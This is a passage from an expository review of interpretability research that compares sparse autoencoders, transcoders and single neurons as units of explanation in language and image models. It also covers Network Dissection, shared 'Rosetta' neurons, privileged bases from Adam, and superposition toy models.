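| GemmaScope2 transcoder | 81.9 | 34.1 | 73.6% | 0.26 |

GemmaScope2 is a collection published by Google DeepMind, and its three autoencoders differ in how sparse their activity is. Bağcı and colleagues trained the BatchTopK autoencoder themselves. A transcoder is a similar tool that imitates the MLP block's computation instead of reconstructing its activity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* as a wider block in which only a few units are active at a time.

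The learned features are easier to describe than the model's own outputs, and the results at layer 16 were similar. The Intruder scores are less encouraging. The judge did no better than guessing on the model's own outputs and still failed about two times in three on the best features in the table.

AutoInterp's low activity threshold probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Most sparse features are zero on most text, but output units rarely are, so the test counts many of their weak responses as activity. Bağcı and colleagues varied the threshold for their own method, which splits units into parts that are also rarely zero. When they raised the threshold from 1% to 25% of the maximum, the method's AutoInterp score in layer 16 rose from 75.9 to 85.5. At 25%, it scored higher than every other method.

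A high score for a single unit can also be misleading. Output 543 in layer 16 scored 0.93 out of 1 with the explanation "mathematical limits and infinity", but the passages that activated it included one about a chicken restaurant and one about the federal no-fly list. The explanation evidently worked well on the test passages but did not cover everything that activated the unit.

All of these scores come from trained models, so they cannot show that training made the units or features interpretable.

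### What the features leave out

An autoencoder only approximates the activity that it describes. Bağcı and colleagues measure the loss in two ways. The first is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is an original activation value, â is its reconstruction and ā is the mean of the original values. A perfect reconstruction gives 100%, and always using the mean gives 0%. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activity. It is zero if the probabilities are identical.

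The GemmaScope2 autoencoders with more interpretable units reconstruct the model's activity less accurately. The version with the best AutoInterp score, 80.2, loses 19.4% of the variance, while the version that scores 73.3 loses 11.3%. The missing part may contain the information a researcher is looking for, and losing it also changes the model's predictions. These figures are for a single layer. Replacing the activity of many layers at once would probably change the predictions more.

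The BatchTopK autoencoder reproduces more of the variance in the model's activity than any of the GemmaScope2 versions, but changes the model's predictions slightly more. Reproducing most of the variance therefore does not guarantee small changes in behaviour, evidently because some small differences in activity affect later layers more than larger ones do.

### Splitting a unit into its meanings

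Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", to separate a unit's meanings without this loss. Their idea is that a unit with several meanings should depend on different inputs for each. Suppose that a unit has incoming weights W and the previous layer's activity is q. The contribution of each input is then

c = W ⊙ q

where ⊙ means that each weight multiplies the matching entry of q. The method has four steps:

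1. Collect the cases that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Compute c for each case and scale it to the same length, so that only the pattern of contributions matters.
3. Group similar patterns with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
4. Create one subunit per group. Each incoming weight goes to the subunits that depend on it most, or to all of them equally if none stands out.

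The subunits' weights always add up to the original weight, so their combined activity equals the original unit's and the model's output stays the same.

Output 139 in layer 16 of Gemma responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and its explanation, "text describing software development and troubleshooting", scored only 0.64. DUNE split the output into 24 subunits. Those that Bağcı and colleagues examined include one for fonts in web design, one for discussions of the Middle East and one for dates in error messages.

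In layer 13, DUNE raised the AutoInterp score from 63.4 to 74.8, still below most of the autoencoders in the comparison. Its Intruder score was 21.6, hardly better than guessing. On text, the method preserves the model's behaviour, but its subunits are not clearly as interpretable as the best learned features.

The results for images are stronger. Bağcı and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of DINOv2, an image model that trains without labels. They measured how similar the top 100 images for each unit were, and how well the presence of a single concept predicted the unit's activity on new images:

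| Units or features | Similarity of top images | Correlation with one concept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | 36.2% | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Random split of each unit | 35.7% | 0.13 | – |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9% | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6% | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9% | 0.34 | 84.3% |

As a control, the random split creates extra subunits without using the contribution patterns. It barely improves the scores, so having more units cannot explain the gain, which depends on which inputs are grouped together. Even so, a correlation of 0.34 means that one concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activity.

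The clustering also gives a rough idea of how many units have several meanings. In one run, it split 673 of the layer's 768 outputs. But this count depends on the settings, and a split only suggests polysemanticity, because a unit could respond to one concept through two different sets of inputs.

To test what the subunits do, Bağcı and colleagues removed objects from captions. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained a certain object, such as a cake. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer "yes" over "no", set the contributing units to zero, and had the model describe the image. Zeroing all of the contributing original units removed the object from 19% of the captions, while doing the same with DUNE subunits removed it from 69%.

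Removing the subunits had a larger effect, but it also removed more of the other objects in the original captions. After the removal, 56% of those objects were still there, compared with 78% for the original units. Stronger interventions on the original units removed the target more often, but they also did more damage to the rest of the caption. Bağcı and colleagues combined the two aims by multiplying the share of targets removed by the share of other objects kept. The best result was 39% for DUNE, 32% for an autoencoder and 23% for the original units. Single outputs therefore contribute to naming an object, but they are so involved in other things that removing them affects much more than the target.

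### Circuits made of single neurons

The case against single neurons looks weaker when researchers use the hidden activations h instead of the outputs m. Arora and colleagues tested both in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model. They looked for the circuit, a small part of the network responsible for one behaviour, that chooses a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" or the harder "The athlete that the managers like does".

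For each type of sentence, they estimated how much every neuron affected the model's preference for the correct verb form, and kept those with the largest effects. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and measured

faithfulness = (p(circuit) − p(nothing)) / (p(model) − p(nothing))

where p is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that all the candidate units are at their averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the behaviour in full. A second test removes the circuit and keeps the rest, in which case the value should fall to 0. This second test matters because a circuit could be sufficient while other neurons do the same job.

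Circuits built from the outputs m had to be about 100 times as large as those built from the hidden activations h. About 200 hidden neurons gave a nearly perfect result on both tests, a description as compact as one using autoencoder features. The number of different neurons may be even lower, because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The model has more than 450,000 hidden neurons.

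In the Gemma comparison, Bağcı and colleagues scored MLP outputs, which Arora and colleagues found to be much less compact than hidden neurons. The gap between 63.4 for MLP outputs and 80 for learned features therefore shows only that learned features are easier to describe than MLP outputs. How they compare with hidden neurons remains open without AutoInterp scores for the hidden neurons of the same model.

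The size of the neuron circuits also depended on how effects were estimated. With integrated gradients, an older technique, they were still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for a particular input. They used the approximations only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the unaltered model. Some of the earlier evidence against single neurons may therefore have been due to a noisy method of finding the important ones.

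Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large effects on one such question, then picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Altering a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states.

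One neuron from the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. By multiplying its activity by values between 0 and 2, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions of this kind. Like the sentiment neuron, it is a single unit whose role researchers could describe and confirmed by intervening.

However, a circuit can be compact without every neuron in it having one clear meaning. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those with large effects, and Arora and colleagues chose them by hand for their descriptions. Some of the descriptions fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *Weight-Sparse Transformers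 Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training models in which each neuron has only a few connections.

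## How supervised, self-supervised and generative training compare

In 2020 Bau and colleagues scored a scene classifier and a generator of kitchen images in the same way, so the counts of interpretable units in the two networks are roughly comparable. But the networks differ in so many ways that the counts alone cannot show what effect the type of training had.

### A scene classifier and a kitchen generator

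| | VGG-16 scene classifier | Kitchen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 1.8 million, 365 kinds of scene | 2.2 million, kitchens only |
| Labels | Scene names | None |
| Layer where object matches peak | Last of 13 convolutional layers | Fifth of 15 |
| Size of that layer | 512 units, 14-by-14 grid | 512 units, 16-by-16 grid |
| Whole objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
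| Colours | 8 | 6 |
| Direction of cause | The picture activates the units | The units help to draw the picture |

The generator's figures may count units instead of concepts. If they do, the generator may match fewer than 19 different objects and fewer than 41 different parts.

Object units can emerge without scene labels, since the generator had no labels and developed them anyway. Labels could still make object units more common.

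The different position of the peak is harder to explain. The generator's object units peak in the middle layers, but Bau and colleagues describe a generator as a classifier in reverse, which would suggest that they should come first. However, the classifier's peak isn't quite at the end of its network, because the last convolutional layer is followed by three fully connected layers, which they did not dissect. Both peaks are therefore a few layers away from the network's most compact description of the picture, which is the label for the classifier and the random vector for the generator.

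Both peaks also occur on grids of similar size, which the scoring method may partly explain. On a 4-by-4 grid, each position covers a square 64 pixels wide in the generator's pictures. A unit there could control whether a kitchen has a stool and still get a low IoU, because its activation map is too coarse to outline the stool. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, since an earlier classifier layer has the same 14-by-14 grid but only 28 object classes.

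One possible reason the generator's units tend to match parts is that drawing an oven requires separate control of its door and its top, while recognising one does not. Another is that kitchens contain fewer kinds of objects than 365 kinds of scene do. The fixed threshold also works against large objects, so if cabinets fill much of a typical kitchen picture, a unit may match half a cabinet more easily than a whole one. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

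The classifier and the generator differ in their test pictures as well as their training pictures. Bau and colleagues scored the classifier's units on photographs of all 365 kinds of scene and the generator's units on generated kitchens, which contain no airplanes for a unit to match. The segmentation network may also make different mistakes on generated pictures than on photographs. Architecture matters too, even when the task stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found different numbers of unique detectors in different classifiers trained on the same photographs.

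### Self-supervised networks with the same architecture

In a better-controlled comparison from 2017, Zhou and colleagues dissected a group of self-supervised networks, twelve according to their text but eleven according to their list of models. One was based on VGG, and the others used AlexNet or something close to it. The training tasks included colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a frame.

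An AlexNet trained on the 365 scene labels had more unique detectors in its last convolutional layer than any of the self-supervised networks. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. However, the puzzle and colouring networks had detectors for people's heads, and the sound network had some object and part detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars may help a network identify where a sound comes from, whereas textures may be enough for colouring a photograph.

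*Network Dissection* argues that units represent the concepts a task requires, and that self-supervised tasks are much less effective at producing interpretable units than training on a large labelled dataset. Its example is a network trained to colour grey images, which had almost no colour detectors. The task is entirely about colour, but the input contained no colours to detect. The result therefore shows that units depend on the network's input, and is only weak evidence that they represent what the task requires.

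Some of the many units labeled as texture detectors may respond to something else, since raters rejected most of the automatic texture labels in the last layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The networks had nearly the same architecture, but they differed in training data as well as task, because several of the self-supervised networks learned from video.

Even so, the shortage of object detectors is hard to dismiss. The lack of labels alone doesn't explain it, because the kitchen generator and the colouring network both learned without human labels, but only the generator had many units for objects and their parts. The training task seems to matter more than whether people labelled the data.

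Many object detectors also emerged in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to caption images. Zhou and colleagues trained this network, a ResNet18 (a fairly small residual network), from scratch on COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each. It passed its features to a recurrent network that wrote the caption. Zhou and colleagues attribute the detectors to the high-level content of language. As with text-to-image models, the captions make the result less surprising. It also can't be compared cleanly with the results from the self-supervised AlexNets, because the captioning network had a different architecture.

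### Units shared between models

Self-supervised training has changed a lot since those experiments. In DINO, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output when the two receive differently altered copies of the same photograph. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs a mostly hidden photograph from the parts left visible. CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for units that such models share with classifiers and generators. They used five networks that take in images: a supervised ResNet50, two versions of DINO, an MAE and a CLIP model. They compared these with three kinds of GAN. Their method needs no list of concepts:

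1. Have a GAN generate 1,600 pictures, and record the activation map of every unit as it does so.
2. Run the pictures through another network and record its activation maps.
3. Enlarge the smaller map in each pair so that the two grids match.
4. Compute the correlation between every unit in the GAN and every unit in the other network.
5. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
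6. Repeat this for the other networks, and keep the GAN units that have a partner in all of them.

For units u and v with activations a and b, the correlation is

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ [(a − μ_u) / σ_u] × [(b − μ_v) / σ_v]

where the sum runs over all N positions in all pictures, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. Two units score highly if they are active in the same places in the same pictures, even if their activity is on different scales. Finally, the researchers grouped GAN units that closely matched one another, so that several units for "face" counted as one concept.

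About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each set of pictures. Pictures of tench, a fish that often appears in an angler's hands, gave units for the fish and for the person's head, hand and shirt. Others matched contours, shading and skin tone. Network Dissection would miss a contour unit unless somebody had labelled contours. Without labels, though, somebody has to look at the pictures afterwards and decide what each unit means. One unit, for example, seemed to match hats until the researchers generated new pictures that activated it and found that it matched red.

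These matches show that some units respond to the same things after very different kinds of training. We can't use them to tell which kind of training produces more interpretable units, because a concept that has a unit in the classifier but none in the MAE isn't counted. As with Network Dissection, a missing match doesn't mean that a network lacks the concept.

The number 50 is also hard to interpret by itself. The method sets no minimum correlation, and the most strongly correlated pair always passes, so any two networks will have at least one match. Most of the models were also trained on ImageNet, so some of what they share may come from that data. Two networks can also make the same mistake. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched units in a GAN and a DINO model were both active where the tongue would normally be.

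*Rosetta Neurons* tests whether the matches carry useful information. The researchers searched for the random input that would make StyleGAN-XL, a large generator trained on ImageNet, reproduce a given photograph. On 5,000 photographs, the copies were somewhat more accurate when the search also tried to make matched units agree. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when pixel errors are smaller, rose from 13.99 with the usual method to 15.42 with matches from all five networks. The researchers also edited images by lowering one or two matched activation maps and searching for a new random input that fitted the change. This let them empty a glass of beer or clear food from a plate.

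This is weaker causal evidence than an ablation, because a new random input can change every unit in the generator. The researchers used this method because changing units directly caused visible defects in large generators that draw many kinds of things. Bau and colleagues may therefore have been able to remove trees cleanly partly because their generator drew only churches.

### Larger models and diffusion transformers

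The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, and the researchers suspected that the noisy picture entering each step influenced the result more than any single unit. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. They matched these with three families of image models: OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2, and Pixio (which learns by masked autoencoding). The units were hidden neurons in the transformers' MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues had found that, in language models, such neurons were more useful than the blocks' outputs.

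The new study used 50,000 generated pictures and a stricter rule, which counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's closest match. It also included the controls that the count of 50 lacked. Untrained networks had very few matches. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one model's recorded activity, so that the two models' responses no longer referred to the same places, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The shared neurons therefore result from training, and the matching procedure alone can't account for them.

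Larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues fitted the formula

R = c × x^α

where R is the number of shared neurons, x is the average number of neurons in the two models and c is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, doubling the number of neurons gives about 1.5 times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls by about a quarter.

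The fit looks very good, with an R² of around 0.99, but each curve for image models has only three to five points. The diffusion models also come from different families, so size is not the only thing that changes along their curve. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no clear trend. Its training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons organise features. If they are right, the growth in shared neurons depends on details of the training task as well as on model size.

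Dravid and colleagues also tested whether shared neurons are easier to interpret. They gave GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, with heat maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of shared neurons that passed this test rose with model size, while the proportion of other neurons that passed fell.

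The judge was reasonably good at predicting a neuron's behaviour. When picking out the pictures that activated a neuron from ten new ones, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test was easy, because the five correct pictures were the next most activating ones and the other five came from the bottom half. It doesn't show how a neuron behaves on the many pictures in between, where Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit did badly. The judge could also accept any consistent pattern, such as stripes or glossy surfaces, so these results aren't comparable with counts of object detectors.

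The clearest evidence of selectivity comes from a language model. One neuron that Pythia-6.9B shares with another model, OPT, responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. Every function a neuron misses lowers its score in this test, whereas a set of top examples doesn't account for misses. However, the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, and the researchers picked the shared one because it was selective for JavaScript.

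Unshared neurons may be more informative than shared ones for comparing kinds of training. Shared neurons in DINOv2 and the diffusion models passed GPT-5.4's test at similar rates, as expected of pairs selected for responding alike, while the rates for unshared neurons differed from model to model. Because shared neurons are a shrinking minority, most of any difference between training methods would lie in neurons this method was not designed to find.

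### Evidence from whole layers

Other studies compare modern training methods more directly, but they measure whole layers. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that in the last block of vision transformers, the patch representations of DINO, MAE and MoCo (a contrastive method) were highly similar to one another, while those of CLIP and a supervised model were not. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) found that self-supervised transformers separated visual attributes better than supervised ones, although they sometimes performed slightly worse.

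That second result need not contradict the 2017 finding, because the two concern different things. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* used linear probes, which combine many units, and a network can separate attributes along such combinations without giving any attribute its own unit. The similarity measure in *Teaching Matters* also misses differences between individual units, because its score stays the same if one layer's axes are rotated, even though rotation changes what each unit responds to. So neither study shows whether DINO or MAE has more concept detectors than a supervised transformer of the same design.

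### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would train one architecture on one set of photographs and change only the task. Training programs usually alter the photographs first, so those alterations would also have to match. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that MAE used only crops and flips, while DINO also changed colours and added blur, and the supervised model used a different set of alterations. Training a network to give the same answer when colours change can lead it to ignore colour. If such a network had few colour detectors, the cause could be the altered photographs rather than the absence of labels.

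Generators are the hardest to include in the comparison because they make pictures from random numbers, while classifiers take pictures as input. One solution is to dissect a GAN's discriminator, which also takes pictures as input. It could have the same architecture as the classifier and learn from the same photographs without their labels. This would test adversarial training, but it wouldn't show how a network organises the process of generating a picture. To study that, researchers could compare one-step diffusion transformers with vision transformers of similar width and depth.

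Researchers should then test all the networks on the same pictures, using the same list of concepts. They would need to score every layer, because the layer with the most matching units may differ between networks, and report both the number of matching units and the number of different concepts. Choosing thresholds on separate pictures would reduce the penalty for large objects. Untrained copies would show how many matches occur without learning, and several training runs per task would show how much the counts vary by chance. Researchers would still need ablations to establish whether the networks use the units.

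Bau and colleagues published their code and trained networks, so anyone could test part of this without new training by running the VGG-16 classifier on the kitchen generator's pictures and counting its detectors again. If the classifier matched about 19 objects instead of 51, and more parts than objects, the choice of pictures would explain most of the difference between the two networks. If it still matched many more objects than parts, the difference would have to come from its architecture or from what it learned during training.

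## Why concepts line up with single units, and why they often do not

Researchers can measure a layer's activity along any direction, and a unit's axis is just one of them. Counting interpretable units makes sense only if units match concepts better than most other directions do. Otherwise, the counts would describe the layer as a whole rather than its individual units.

### Units and random directions

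Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that single high-level units were no different from random combinations of them, which are sums of a layer's units with randomly drawn weights. According to Vitalab's 2021 summary of the paper, published under the same title, many of the images that gave such a sum its highest values were related in meaning. Szegedy and colleagues took this as a sign that the whole space of units matters more than the individual units.

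In 2017, Zhou and colleagues took as their default hypothesis that typical directions in a layer are interpretable. The alternative was that training settles on a special basis in which units line up with concepts. To test the two, they rotated the layer's axes, which loses no information but makes each new axis a mixture of all the old units. The new axes should match about as many concepts as the units did if typical directions are interpretable, and fewer if the units are special.

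The researchers used conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, which has 256 units. They replaced the layer's activity f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a random 256-by-256 rotation matrix, and scored the new axes with Network Dissection as if they were units. Each old unit typically has a weight of about 1/16 on each new axis, so no single unit dominates. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also lowered the count, and larger ones lowered it more. Full rotations of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet, had a similar effect.

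The rotation does not have to change the network's answers. If the later layers compute g(f(x)), a network that first multiplies the rotated activity by the transpose Qᵀ gets f(x) back and gives the same output. Zhou and colleagues also checked that later layers can learn from rotated activity. They froze the convolutional layers of the AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, gave the three fully connected layers new random weights, and trained those layers again:

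| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 50.3% |
| Top layers retrained, no rotation | 51.9% |
| Top layers retrained, activity rotated | 51.7% |

The alignment between units and concepts is therefore real, but the later layers can classify scenes accurately without it. This makes accuracy a poor guide to interpretability, since two networks can give identical answers even when one has five times as many detectors as the other.

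The conflict with Szegedy and colleagues probably arises because they looked only at the images that scored highest along a direction, whereas IoU is measured over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found rotated axes, including one for heads, that looked convincing on their top images but had a lower IoU than the best single unit. The top images were similarly misleading for Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit.

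The rotation test has two limits. First, it compares units only with random directions, so it cannot show that units are the best directions. Sparse autoencoders exist because many researchers expect to find better ones. Second, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activity after the layer had finished its own computation. Their result shows that later layers can work with input that is not aligned to single units. It does not show whether conv5 could have computed the same things if its units had mixed concepts from the start.

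### Why a nonlinear function favours the unit axes

Suppose that one layer computes z = W₁x and the next computes W₂z, with nothing in between. For any matrix M that has an inverse,

W₂z = (W₂M⁻¹)(Mz)

so a network that stores Mz instead of z, and adjusts the next layer's weights to match, gives the same output. The task provides no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis non-privileged, and their examples include word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words.

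This freedom disappears if a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so if two units have the values 3 and −2, it changes them to 3 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives the same point the coordinates 3.5 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −2 again. ReLU can remove the negative value only if that value has its own axis.

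Putting a feature on a single unit can help a network because each unit applies its own cut-off. If one unit carries the evidence for dogs and another the evidence for trees, each can cut off weak evidence for its own object. If both units carry mixtures, a cut-off that removes weak evidence for dogs also affects trees. Elhage and colleagues call the units a privileged basis because of this effect, which they describe as an incentive that other pressures can outweigh.

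The same incentive may explain why Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits among hidden neurons than among MLP outputs. Zhou and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, a common training technique, weakens the alignment between concepts and units in image classifiers by letting the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

### A preferred basis in the residual stream

By this reasoning, a transformer's residual stream should have no preferred basis, because the layers read from it and write to it only through weighted sums. But Tim Dettmers found that in large models, a few of the stream's coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. This is evidence against the prediction, because if features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would be spread over many coordinates.

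In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of the privileged basis in a language model with 200 million parameters. The model's residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them reached values above 6 or below −6.

They measured how far the coordinates were from an arbitrary basis with

kurtosis = mean of (a − ā)⁴ / [mean of (a − ā)²]²

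where a is the value of one coordinate and ā is the mean over all coordinates for the same piece of text. A few extreme values make the kurtosis large. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates would follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation of the same activity brought it down to almost exactly 3. A value of 3 would not have proved that the basis was arbitrary, but a higher value does show that some coordinates are special.

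The researchers then changed the model in several ways to rule out possible causes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, with a version that treats all directions alike | Extreme values remain |
| Rotate the weights of the trained model | Predictions almost unchanged |
| Train with one fixed rotation between the stream and all the layers | Predictions as good; kurtosis about 3 in the stream, but high in the basis the layers compute in |
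| Train with a different rotation for every read and write | Predictions as good; kurtosis about 3 in the stream and only slightly raised inside the layers |

Computer arithmetic has limited precision, which can make it useful for a model to keep large and small numbers in separate coordinates. If a trained model relied on this, rotating its weights should hurt its performance. The rotations do no harm, which is evidence against this explanation. They also show that a transformer can learn just as well without a preferred basis in its residual stream, so the alignment seems to be a side effect of training.

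That left the optimiser, which turns errors into weight changes. Most language models use Adam, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's own recent gradients. A gradient measures how much the error would change with the weight. If one weight has a gradient of 1 and another 0.1, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the first ten times as much. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the weights before training and rotating them back afterwards produces the same model as before with SGD, but a different one with Adam.

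Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that Adam aligns features with the axes but did not claim to have proved it. The follow-up treats Adam's role as established, but how Adam produces the alignment is still unclear. Diego Caples, one of its authors, says only that Adam's separate statistics for each dimension "somehow" have this effect. He attributes the lack of a preferred basis under SGD to chance, since SGD does not oppose aligned features but a random starting point is very unlikely to produce them.

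A coordinate can also stand out without representing a concept. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced the extreme coordinates in the last layer of many models to a simple tendency to predict common words. When a common word would be wrong, the other coordinates counterbalance the extreme ones. People can describe what these extreme coordinates do, but it is quite unlike detecting a concept such as trees.

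### Storing more features than dimensions

Even units with a nonlinear activation function often respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit that Dreyer and colleagues found near the output of a ResNet50, which responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such units arise because a network has more features to represent than it has units. The 2022 toy model by Elhage and colleagues shows when it helps for features to share units.

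The model receives a list of feature values x, most of them zero, compresses it into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature has a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can store both features by giving them the weights 1 and −1, so that

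h = x₁ − x₂,  x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU removes the negative copy. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. For example, the values 0.8 and 0.3 come back as 0.5 and 0. The square of the smaller value is 1/6 on average, so the two errors add up to 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which gives

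cost of sharing = p²/3

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other. The error is then the variance of the missing feature. Its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3, so

cost of storing one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing is better if p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. The advantage grows quickly as the features become rarer:

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of storing one |
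|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

The break-even point depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where each feature is active with probability p and always has the value 1 when active. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p², while storing one feature and reading the other as zero gives a loss of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the missing feature is read as its mean instead of zero, the loss from storing only one feature drops to p − p², and the break-even point falls to 1/3. In every version, sharing is better when features are rare enough, because its loss depends on how often both are active at once.

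ReLU is essential to this result. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear formula recovers only half of the variance of each feature from h, however rare the features are. Losing half the variance of each of two equal features gives the same total error as losing all of one, so sharing does not help a linear model.

With more features, the trained models form regular patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the model gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and did not store the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored the four most important as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. As the researchers varied how rare and how important a feature was, the model switched abruptly between not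 storing it, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats such arrangements as a way to divide up a limited budget. Shi and colleagues give the share that feature i receives as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Two opposite features in one dimension get 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane get 2/3 each, and if only one of them is active, ReLU recovers it exactly. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel out, and the result looks the same as if none were.

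Features that rarely appear together should be better suited to sharing a unit. If lipstick and wild boars almost never appear in the same picture, a unit that represents both will rarely cause errors. Chairs and tables would be a much worse pair because they often appear together. This may be one reason why polysemantic units combine things that seem unrelated to people.

The toy model is weaker evidence about units than about dimensions. Its ReLU acts on the output, so the compressed layer h has no preferred basis, and its features may point in any direction. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

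### Sharing by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that features can end up on the same unit even when there are enough units for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second cause of polysemanticity that can operate alongside a shortage of units.

Their model is similar to the toy model above, but it also has a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. The penalty acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special without a nonlinear function in the hidden layer. It also starts a competition between the units. If w is one of a feature's weights and W is the full list of that feature's weights, then without interference from other features, the size of w changes at a rate proportional to

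(1 − ‖W‖²)|w| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the second reduces all of them equally. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until a single unit carries the feature. Usually this is the unit that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

Two features sometimes start with the same favourite unit. With m units, the chance of this for any given pair is 1/m, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In about half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and the one with the smaller weight has to move to another unit. In the other half the signs are opposite, as in the two-feature example, and both features stay. The expected number of shared units is therefore about

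n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared units in a layer of 256 units and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models with that many features and 256 to 4,096 units, and the results followed the formula fairly closely.

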